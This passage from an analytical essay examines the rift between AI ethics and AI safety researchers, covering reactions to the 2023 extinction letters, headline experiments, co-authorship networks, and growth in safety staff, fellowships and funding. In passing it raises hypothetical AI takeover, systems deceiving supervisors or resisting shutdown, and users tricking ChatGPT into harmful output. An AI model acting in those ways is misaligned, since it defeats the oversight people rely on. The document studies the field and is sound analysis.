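Some of the anger was about credit. Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google under pressure in 2019 and now ran the Signal Foundation, called Hinton's warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour". She complained that he had not shown up when Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" with others, were taking real risks much earlier in their careers. A more accurate forecast from Hinton would not have answered this complaint. Baum had expected respected insiders to persuade people whom outsiders would alienate. Hinton was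 an insider in deep learning, but Whittaker saw him as a latecomer to criticism of the industry.

LeCun called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", a phrase Taylor (2023) used in the headline of *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. His opinion had hardly changed since 2016. He and Hinton had defended deep learning together against its critics as recently as 2022, according to VentureBeat, but by late 2023 they were arguing in public about whether it could kill everyone.

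The best-known changes of mind in 2023 were towards alarm, and Hinton's was the clearest. LeCun, Ng and Gebru are not good examples of backlash, because LeCun and Ng were repeating old objections more forcefully and Gebru had criticised effective altruism's influence on AI safety before the first letter appeared. Less famous researchers may have reacted differently, but the share of respondents who wanted more safety research was about the same in the October 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) as a year earlier.

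### Accelerationists and the "TESCREAL" argument

A third camp saw caution itself as the danger. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls its members AI accelerationists in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). They fear that safety rules will slow or stop progress that could make people far better off, and they generally want companies to be free to develop AI as fast as they can. His examples are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and LeCun. Only LeCun is an AI researcher, which is a reason not to treat the movement's loud presence on social media as evidence of what the field thinks.

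Häggström openly sympathizes with the safety camp and considers ethics and safety researchers natural allies against the accelerationists. But he observes that people have proposed every possible alliance of two camps against the third. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Tegmark that AI posed no existential threat. They agreed on little else, since LeCun wanted AI to advance quickly and Mitchell worried about its present harms.

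In a 2024 article, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced AI safety research and accelerationism to the same group of overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share a vision of technological utopia and have roots in eugenics. According to Häggström, Torres also infers that safety researchers who now ask for a slowdown cannot be trusted, because they will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment.

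Häggström grants that part of this fits the facts, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and went on building more powerful systems. But he objects to what he calls "grievance archaeology", and accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton misleadingly. Hinton ranks the threat of superior digital intelligence above bias and discrimination, then adds that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says Gebru and Torres left out that addition.

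A history of ideas can explain why a group asks some questions and neglects others, and it gives ethics researchers a reason to be wary of working with people whose ideals they reject. But it isn't evidence about whether an advanced AI would resist being switched off. Many safety researchers came to the subject through machine learning and subscribe to none of the seven ideologies, so it would be unfair to judge them by the field's intellectual origins.

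### A quarrel older than the letters

Two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a talk in Texas about his new work on AI safety. He said he had only recently learned that AI ethics and AI safety were different communities that "despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Häggström thinks the joke is overdone but partly true.

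The split between AI ethics and AI safety predates the 2023 letters, though the letters may have deepened it. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) reports interviews with experts who already thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing issues. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces the worry about diverted resources to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, and Krueger remembers similar complaints from the same years.

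By 2023, the group of people warning about AI had changed. The most famous of them in 2014 were a physicist, a philosopher and an entrepreneur, and critics could say they didn't understand AI. In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies were among those who signed a public warning. Critics could hardly accuse these executives of not understanding AI, but could ask what they stood to gain.

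### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction claim starts from the fact that attention and money are limited. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told VentureBeat that worry is "in infinite supply" but research funding is not. He feared that constant repetition would convince people that only threats to civilisation matter, much as repetition makes a belief plausible in Kuran and Sunstein's cascades. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Guillaume Lajoie, Dhanya Sridhar and two co-authors added that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so attention concentrates on one issue. *Nature* took the same side in an editorial that June. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its advice to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

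Even when resources are limited, more money for safety need not mean less for ethics, because alarm can also increase the total. Suppose donors spend $100 million a year on AI's harms, $60 million on ethics and $40 million on safety. If the total is fixed and safety rises to $70 million, ethics falls to $30 million. If alarm doubles the total and safety gets $120 million, ethics gets $80 million, a third more than before, though its share falls from 60% to 40%. An ethics researcher could then correctly complain that her field's share had shrunk, and a safety researcher could correctly reply that funding for ethics had grown.

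The rest of 2023 looks more like the second case. Häggström cites before-and-after comparisons suggesting that AI ethics received substantially more attention and resources after the spring letters, though he stresses that the letters may not have caused this. The Ford Foundation, for instance, gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later gives the distraction claim more support, since three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. Its organisers argued that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

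In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reviewed step by step the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate harms. They judged it largely unsupported, because attention to those harms had not fallen and in some cases had grown. This is the best reply to the argument, but AI ethics might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction, and nobody can observe what would have happened. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested, citing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

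People also disagree about what would count as a distraction. Whittaker calls existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and on that view money spent on it is wasted even if the ethics budget doubles. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance will think the same money well spent, so funding figures can't settle the disagreement.

### What headlines did to 10,800 readers

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They randomly divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

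The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If existential headlines distract from immediate harms, people who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group does.

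The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested, because with many tests, some results are likely to look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
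| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, also made immediate harms seem slightly more plausible. Only one result suggests distraction, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study. It just missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall as large as 0.42 is very unlikely, but the study could have missed a fall of 0.1 or 0.2.

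An earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström describes, had a similar result. People who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethical problems.

Hoes and Gilardi's participants were members of the public recruited through a survey website, not AI researchers or people with grants to award. The distraction claim is mostly about competition for limited resources, such as newspaper space, legislators' time and foundations' budgets, whereas participants could rate every danger ten out of ten. They rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of immediate harms, which suggests they weren't weighing one against the other very carefully. The studies are good evidence against the idea that readers who start to fear extinction stop caring about bias. Programme officers choosing between two proposals and students choosing a thesis topic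 are in a different position, because they have to pick one option over another.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Ryan Calo, the law professor who had raised the distraction worry with Crawford in 2016, made the fullest case against the companies' motives in an essay for Undark. He argued that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs a company little, while reducing bias, surveillance or energy use costs a lot, and that shareholders had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off ethics and privacy staff. He also wrote that "Doomsaying is great marketing," because a product that might end the world must also be very powerful. In his account, customers hear that they will fall behind without AI, and governments hear that they must beat China to it.

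Others made the charge more bluntly. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, told Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, thought much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (quoted in AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023).

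Several leaders of AI companies did not repeat the warnings of extinction, which suggests that the warnings were not a good way to sell AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon, and Meta's leaders played the danger down. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere and a former Google researcher, told the *Financial Times* that fears of extinction were a distraction from real risks, as Fortune (2023) reported. His company sold AI systems to businesses, which such warnings would presumably put off. The timing also fits poorly with a sales motive, because Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, before OpenAI existed and years before it had a product to sell.

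Hinton and Bengio are even harder to see as salesmen, since Hinton gave up his job at Google before he spoke and Bengio was a professor in Montreal. Calo thought most signatories were genuinely concerned, but argued that market forces helped make their concern prominent. He could still be right if the warnings were sincere, because a sincere warning can be good for business and a company can choose which of its employees' worries to publicise.

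Dietterich applied the same reasoning to the nonprofits, pointing out that the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety raise money by convincing donors that existential risk is real. He added that researchers like himself get funding by convincing governments and companies that better AI will bring benefits. Dismissing claims because of such incentives would mean dismissing most of the claims on every side of this dispute.

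It is unclear whether the charge kept anyone out of safety research. A doctoral student who regards safety as corporate publicity could reasonably avoid the field or choose to work on it outside a company. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask whether the researchers who worried most about hype thought less of safety work.

### Who would write the rules

Jernite suspected that something like regulatory capture, in which companies bend their industry's rules to their own advantage, was behind proposals to license AI developers. He told VentureBeat that existential risk lets companies claim they should be the ones to make the rules. OpenAI had meanwhile threatened to leave the European Union if the EU's law was too strict.

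In October 2023 Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to bring about rules that would burden their smaller competitors. LeCun agreed with him, according to Business Insider. Such rules could plausibly have this effect. If a licence cost $5 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork, Google could easily pay, but a company with $3 million in the bank would go out of business. Developers who give their models away would also suffer, because they can't control or report on what other people do with them. Meta, LeCun's employer, released its models this way, so it too had an interest in the outcome.

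Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, a fact that did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big companies. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes this and a reply from Musk, who thought the danger lay in enormous computing clusters "that cost billions of dollars", not in small startups.

Musk's answer is better, even though he had an AI company of his own. Hinton's departure is evidence of his motives, but a rule can favour large companies whatever the motives of those who first proposed it. Musk's remark is about the rule itself. If regulators set the threshold high enough, only companies that can afford billions of dollars of computing have to comply. The pause letter's signatories had asked for something similar, with oversight of "highly capable AI systems" and large pools of computing power. They also asked for developers to be liable for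 harm, which no company would want.

The companies' behaviour a year later also counts against the charge that they wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047, a bill aimed at preventing catastrophes that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Companies with that motive should have welcomed the bill. But they may have wanted only rules they had written themselves, as Jernite argued.

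### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is a better guide to the split than what researchers say about each other online. In a study published in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller reported that 83.1% of the co-author links they counted were between people in the same field. How much this shows about the split depends on how they assigned researchers to fields.

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning in general, five cover NLP and three specialise in ethics or trustworthy AI. They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard the irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. This screening was necessary because, in a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the search terms misclassified 41% of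 the irrelevant papers as safety and 56% as ethics.

Each paper's score is the number of safety terms divided by the number of all matching terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term gets 0.75. About 45% of papers had only safety terms, 46% had only ethics terms and 9.5% had both. Some choices in the lists are arbitrary. "Interpretability" and "human feedback" count as safety, while "transparency" and "misinformation" count as ethics, so a paper explaining why a bank's model refuses loans could count as either, depending on its wording.

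A high share of co-author links within each field means little until we compare it with what chance would produce. Suppose 60% of researchers work on safety and 40% on ethics, and they choose co-authors at random. Then 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) would be two safety researchers and 16% (0.4 × 0.4) would be two ethics researchers, so homophily, the share of links within a field, would be 52% even if no one preferred co-authors from their own field.

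For the real network, Roytburg and Miller report only that the result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but their other figures allow an estimate of how much homophily chance would produce. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stayed within their own field. For every link between the fields, that implies about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links stayed within a field, which matches their 83.1%. It also implies that safety researchers account for about 55% of the ends of these links. Random pairing would then produce homophily of 0.55² + 0.45², or about 50%. Links between the fields made up 17% of the total instead of the expected 50%, so they were about a third as common as they would be under random pairing.

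The true gap is smaller than that. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who focus exclusively on one field, but this can't be quite right, because a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. If Ana and Ben write a paper about reward hacking, neither can count as exclusively an ethics author. An exclusive safety author could therefore never be linked to an exclusive ethics author, and homophily would be 100%. Presumably they assigned each author to the field that appeared more in that author's papers, including many of the 51% who had used terms from both.

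Even then, writing a paper together makes two people look more alike. Ana and Ben's joint paper makes both of them more likely to be labelled as safety researchers, whatever else they work on. Roytburg and Miller tested for chance partly by shuffling the labels among authors 1,000 times, which removes this effect from the comparison but not from the 83.1%. Some of the difference between 50% and 83% therefore comes from the method, and the published figures don't show how much.

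Roytburg and Miller's measure of distance suggests a milder divide. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be connected in this way to a given safety researcher than to another given ethics researcher.

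Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 53% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration arises because a few people in any such network write a great many papers.

Specialists usually write with others in their own field, so rare co-authorship between AI ethics and AI safety researchers need not indicate hostility. Co-authorship between computer vision and speech recognition researchers might be just as rare, but Roytburg and Miller made no such comparison. They also left out preprints, company reports and journals, where ethics and safety researchers may mix more or less than they do at conferences.

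### Did the gap widen after 2023?

Roytburg and Miller's single figure of 83% for 2020 to 2025 can't show whether the separation grew after the 2023 letters. The share could have been 83% throughout, or it could have risen from 75% before 2023 to 87% afterwards, if two thirds of the links came from the later years. Aaronson's joke and the older complaints show that the communities were already apart in 2022, so letters published the following spring can't have caused that earlier separation.

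Homophily for each year would be easy to calculate from the same data. Papers published in the summer of 2023 usually began as projects in 2022, so the letters would first affect the figures for 2024. Even a clear rise could have another explanation, because safety research was growing quickly, and newcomers who write their first papers with the people who trained them will raise homophily even if they have no opinion of the other camp. The evidence would be more convincing if pairs who had written together across the divide before 2023 stopped doing so while pairs within each field continued.

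### Proposals to join the fields

Some people tried to reconcile the two communities before the letters. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) looked for ways existing systems could increase known existential risks, so that research on today's harms would also be relevant to catastrophe. The pause letter later cited their paper. In December 2022, after users had tricked the newly released ChatGPT into producing drug recipes and racist abuse, the blogger Scott Alexander urged people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared "murderbots" to get on the same side. He thought both groups had the same problem, because the companies did not know how to control their systems.

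Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a wider definition of AI safety in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They reviewed the literature and found much safety work on practical problems in current systems. They argued that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance from people who doubt that AI poses such a risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reaches a similar position by philosophical argument and rejects any sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic and other harms.

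If Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are right, alarm makes some researchers less willing to do safety work because it makes the work seem to require a belief in existential risk. The reading study by Gates and Burns points the same way, since its participants disliked an emphasis on existential risk, although nobody tracked what they worked on afterwards. However, the researchers who answered ESPAI saw a broad definition of safety research, and most wanted more of it, so broadening the term further might not win over many more of them.

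A broad definition also has drawbacks for people whose main fear is extinction. If making a chatbot more accurate counts as safety, a company can report that it has doubled its safety research even if no one has studied whether a more capable system would deceive its supervisors. Roytburg and Miller mention a related complaint, "safetywashing", about benchmarks that appear to measure safety but don't. On the ethics side, anyone who accepts Torres's argument will see a merger as a way for the richer movement to absorb the poorer one. Engineers complain that ethicists' calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into something they can build.

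Häggström suggests that safety researchers could make peace with AI ethics researchers more easily if they talked less about longtermism. He argues that people can object to being killed by a machine within a decade without a theory about trillions of future people, and that the theory may even imply the matter can wait. This change would remove one of Gebru's objections, but it would not persuade critics who think such a machine is imaginary.

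Roytburg and Miller propose changes to researchers' daily work. Researchers could build benchmarks that test both whether a model resists manipulation and whether it treats groups fairly. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside models could help ethicists audit for bias, and ethicists' methods for consulting the public could help safety researchers decide whose values a system should follow. A student could start on these projects without joining either camp. Roytburg and Miller also want workshops and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. This would reduce homophily at those events even if the two groups' opinions of each other didn't improve.

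## Applications, jobs and money in safety research, 2015 to 2026

Many more people were working on AI safety in 2025 than in 2023. Public alarm may have brought them in, but so may money, new jobs and progress in AI. Nobody keeps a register of safety researchers, so the figures on how many people entered the field come from separate counts, mostly by organisations describing their own programmes.

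*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives the broadest count, which covers the field's staff. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers applications to a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs about 120 people per cohort with experienced safety researchers. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a page about one of its online courses, gives the number of people the organisation has trained. Anthropic counts the participants in its Fellows Program, who spend four months on safety research with a mentor from the company. The sources on funding are Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient Giving is the field's largest donor and was called Open Philanthropy when it helped pay for the 2015 grants.

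| Source | What it counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Full-time technical safety staff | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) |
| *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Full-time policy, governance and advocacy staff | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) |
| MATS | Completed applications, summer rounds | 1,184 (2024) | 2,210 (2026) |
| BlueDot Impact | People trained since 2022 | – | More than 10,000 |
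| Anthropic | Fellows since early 2025 | – | More than 200 |
| Coefficient Giving; Manifund | The donor's commitments to technical safety, security and training | $168 million (2024) | $351 million (2025) |

### Counting the staff

The staff count covers organisations that one analyst found through web searches and an AI research tool. In September 2025 the list had 68 active technical organisations with about 620 staff, and 45 policy, governance and advocacy organisations with 489. The UK AI Security Institute was the largest technical employer, with 50 people. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, so these four companies employed about one in seven of the technical staff.

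A reader who does technical safety research at a university objected that this method counts people at safety organisations but misses those who do the same work elsewhere without calling it safety research. It also misses professors who add one alignment project to their laboratories, which is the kind of entry into the field that many of Gates's interviewees had in mind.

Some of the numbers are too high. The list counts 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. It also counts 15 people at the AI Now Institute, although the institute's Sarah Myers West had dismissed much of the talk of extinction as rhetoric. One technical organisation, Apart Research, appears twice.

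The growth figures are less reliable than the totals. About 60% of the policy, governance and advocacy staff in 2025 worked for organisations that already existed in 2022. Those organisations may have hired a lot of people in three years, or the earlier count may have missed them, so the fivefold rise is probably an overestimate.

Founding dates are more useful for judging the effect of 2023. About 240 of the 620 technical staff worked for organisations founded in 2023 or later. The AI Security Institute is the most plausible example of alarm creating jobs, because the British government set it up in 2023, when the warnings were in the news and the government was preparing its summit. But safety organisations were already multiplying before 2023. The analyst dates the start of rapid growth in technical safety to around 2020, and an exponential curve with 21% more staff each year fits the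 data from 2010 to 2025 fairly well. This curve doesn't suggest a jump after 2023, but the list could easily hide one because it has only one staff figure per organisation.

The company figures already look out of date. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on safety. If 150 of the 200 fellows had finished by then, more than 50 had joined, exceeding the whole Anthropic team in the 2025 list. Either the team grew very quickly or the list underestimated its size.

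### A larger field or a larger share

Technical safety staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 26% a year, but AI research as a whole was growing too, so the doubling doesn't mean that a typical AI researcher became more likely to choose safety. The pool of conference authors that AI Impacts sampled grew roughly fivefold between 2016 and 2022, or about 32% a year. If AI research kept up that pace from 2022 to 2025, it grew 2.3-fold and safety's share of it fell by about an eighth. If it slowed to 15% a year, safety's share rose by about a third.

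Two conferences are an imperfect measure of the whole field, since they could have grown by drawing work away from other conferences. Still, the calculation shows that the staff count alone can't establish a shift towards safety.

Conference papers give a rough idea of safety's share of AI research. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, of which about 3,500 (3.4%) used safety terms and passed their screening. This estimate is generous because their list of safety terms was broad and some of the conferences specialised in ethics or trustworthy AI. Without yearly figures, we can't tell whether the share was rising.

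### Who applies to MATS

MATS publishes more about its applicants than any other programme. More people apply for summer places than winter ones, so it makes sense to compare each round with the same season a year earlier.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Share at doctoral level |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 20% |
| Winter 2025 | 878 | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 28% |
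| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 8% |

Summer applications rose by 23% in 2025 and by 52% in 2026. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, had given a higher figure of 70% a year in September 2025. He also reported in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) that applications to BlueDot Impact were growing 4.7-fold a year. Kidd asked whether 70% was the growth rate of AI safety. It probably isn't, because applications growing at that rate would increase almost fivefold in three years, while the number of technical staff only doubled between 2022 and 2025. Interest in safety work therefore seems to have grown much faster than the number of jobs.

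Even the 52% rise in 2026 may not be real. That summer, MATS replaced separate reviews by each mentor's team with one central review. In summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of the people who began an application and about 7% of those who completed every stage. With 1,454 completed applications, those rates imply that about 2,400 people began one. If the 2026 figure of 2,210 includes everyone who submitted the first stage, the number of applicants may have fallen slightly.

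Applicants with research training became more common, at least until winter 2026 (see the doctoral column). Their number rose from about 240 in summer 2024 to about 360 in winter 2026, even though winter is the quieter season. The drop to 8% in summer 2026 is probably an error or a change in the form, since the education levels for that cohort add up to only 75%, compared with nearly 100% for the others.

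Applications also rose outside AI safety. Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions' *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026) reports that the European Union's main postdoctoral fellowships drew 26.7% more applications in 2026 than in 2025. Applications for the European Research Council's grants to early-career scientists rose by 60%. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), summarising a report in *Nature*, attributes the increase partly to AI tools that make application text easier to produce and partly to wider eligibility. A MATS application takes only one or two hours, according to MATS, and AI could shorten that further. Applying is therefore weaker evidence of willingness to work on safety than it used to be.

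### How MATS chooses

In summer 2026, most MATS applicants failed at one of two stages. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers, excluding seven duplicates.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received a work test, interview or other serious consideration | 519 | 23.6% |
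| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The steepest cut came between the first screen and the mentors, when a language model graded applicants against set criteria. For empirical research, which attracted three quarters of them, the score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS first multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants each earned 80 out of 100 for research skills, the one who had worked on similar safety problems would get 0.50 × 1.0 × 80 = 40 points for them, and the one from a distant field would get 0.50 × 0.60 × 80 = 24. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it puts established researchers who have just become alarmed,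 and have never worked on anything similar, at a considerable disadvantage.

The score only partly identified the people mentors wanted. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* measured how well the score separated ranked from unranked applicants, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.82 for the whole pool and 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. For 87 applicants who also took a work test designed by Anthropic, the score had almost no correlation with the test result. These 87 had already passed the earlier stages, which makes any correlation harder to see, but luck probably played a part in who got in.

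### Where the fellows went

In spring 2026, when MATS advertised its autumn fellowship, it counted 527 alumni and reported that 80% of those who had graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. By August it had 631 alumni and reported a share of 75% for those who had graduated before 2026. Its main web page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gives the 75% figure without the date restriction.

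The figure could have fallen without people leaving safety. If the earlier graduates stayed at 80%, and the 2025 graduates made up two fifths of the larger group, about two thirds of the 2025 graduates were working in the field. Some of the others may still have been studying or looking for work.

The organisation reported these figures on its own success, and a separate survey shows how much such results can depend on the method. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a voluntary questionnaire from the programme. MATS warned that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful. Of the 106 it could match to a cohort, about 95% were affiliated with a safety organisation. That is 15 to 20 percentage points above the programme's broader figures, and much of the difference probably comes from who chose to reply.

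Even a perfect count would be weak evidence that the fellowship, let alone public alarm, caused anyone to enter the field. People who give up three months for safety research are usually committed to it already, and many would have found another way in. A better test would be to follow the 63 people whom mentors ranked in summer 2026 but who went on the waiting list. If most of them were working on safety two years later, the fellowship would have made less difference than the 75% suggests.

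The alumni survey indicates that people committed to safety research lacked things an alarming article can't provide. When MATS asked how the programme had helped, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

### Applications and the waves

The published MATS series begins with summer 2024, too late to show what happened in 2023. In May 2023, weeks after the pause letter, *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* reported that the programme had advertised on Twitter and through Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety for YouTube and TikTok. MATS expected the average applicant to be weaker as a result, but had "yet to see a massive influx" from these sources. This was before applications closed, and the remark doesn't cover people who heard of MATS in other ways. But if the letter had led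 thousands of people to look for safety work, MATS should have noticed an increase.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% in summer 2025. New places alone would have raised the acceptance rate, so willingness to do safety work, or at least to take up a fellowship in it, must have increased. The 2023 letters may have contributed, but so may ChatGPT, several generations of stronger models and MATS's growing reputation. MATS alumni have gone on to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so some applicants may mainly want a job at one of those companies.

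The September 2026 wave allows a cleaner comparison because it has an exact starting date. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 9 September. Several application rounds closed around then.

| Round | Applications closed in 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| MATS autumn fellowship | 7 June | Three months before Coxon's post |
| MATS winter fellowship | 6 September | Three days before |
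| Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship | 13 September | Four days after |
| Anthropic Fellows, January cohort | 18 October | Over five weeks after |
| MATS Residency | 31 October | Over seven weeks after |

Applications for that winter's MATS programme closed three days before Coxon's post, too early for an engineer who wanted to join after reading it. The ERA:AI fellowship, a ten-week programme on catastrophic AI risk, was still open. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* (Reuben, 2026) had advertised it on 31 August. The MATS Residency, which supports researchers for 6 to 24 months, was also open and had been accepting applications since 25 August.

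None of these programmes has published the number of applications it received, so the effect of the September wave on entry is still unknown. Daily figures would be more informative than totals. The Residency was open for 15 days before Coxon's post and more than seven weeks after it, so a sudden rise on 10 September would be hard to attribute to anything but the wave. The last few days of ERA:AI's application round would normally be busy anyway, so its figures would have to be compared with the end of an earlier round.

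Any effect on the number of people working in safety will take longer to appear. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) notes that many winter programmes had closed by October and that application windows are short. Someone who decided to change careers in September might start a fellowship in mid-2027 and a permanent job months after that.

### Money that arrived before the alarm

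Donations could explain much of the field's growth, even without press coverage. By rough estimates, all spending on AI safety came to about $9 million in 2017, while donors linked to effective altruism alone spent about $40 million in 2019. The two estimates used different methods, but that is unlikely to account for the whole increase, which came between the waves of public alarm in 2014–2016 and 2023.

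The latest increase in funding also began before the latest wave of public alarm. Coefficient Giving had already doubled its commitments between 2024 and 2025. On 9 September 2026, within hours of Coxon's resignation post, it announced that it was urgently scaling up. It described changes it had made over the previous year and a half and said it was acting because transformative AI might arrive soon. Anyone who later finds that safety hiring jumped in late 2026 will have to separate the effect of the resignation from that of the money.

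The 13 funders that Manifund lists gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund describes many of the numbers as best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The $1 billion it expects from Coefficient Giving is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation, which was expected to give $250 million, had not published a list of its safety grants by November. Even so, the money available probably more than doubled in a year.

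*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how funding and community-building work together. It argues that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk formed an epistemic culture, a community with a shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions sustain this community, and its members take its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* similarly reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade and created "a pipeline of talent".

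On this account, a student joins a reading group, takes a course, wins a fellowship and gets a job, and at each step she meets people who take existential risk seriously. She doesn't need to have seen a frightening headline. This fits the growth of safety research in years when the press paid little attention to it. But the account doesn't show how many of these people would have stayed out of the field without the community, and it is a weaker explanation for people like Hinton, who were already successful and didn't need a course or a grant.

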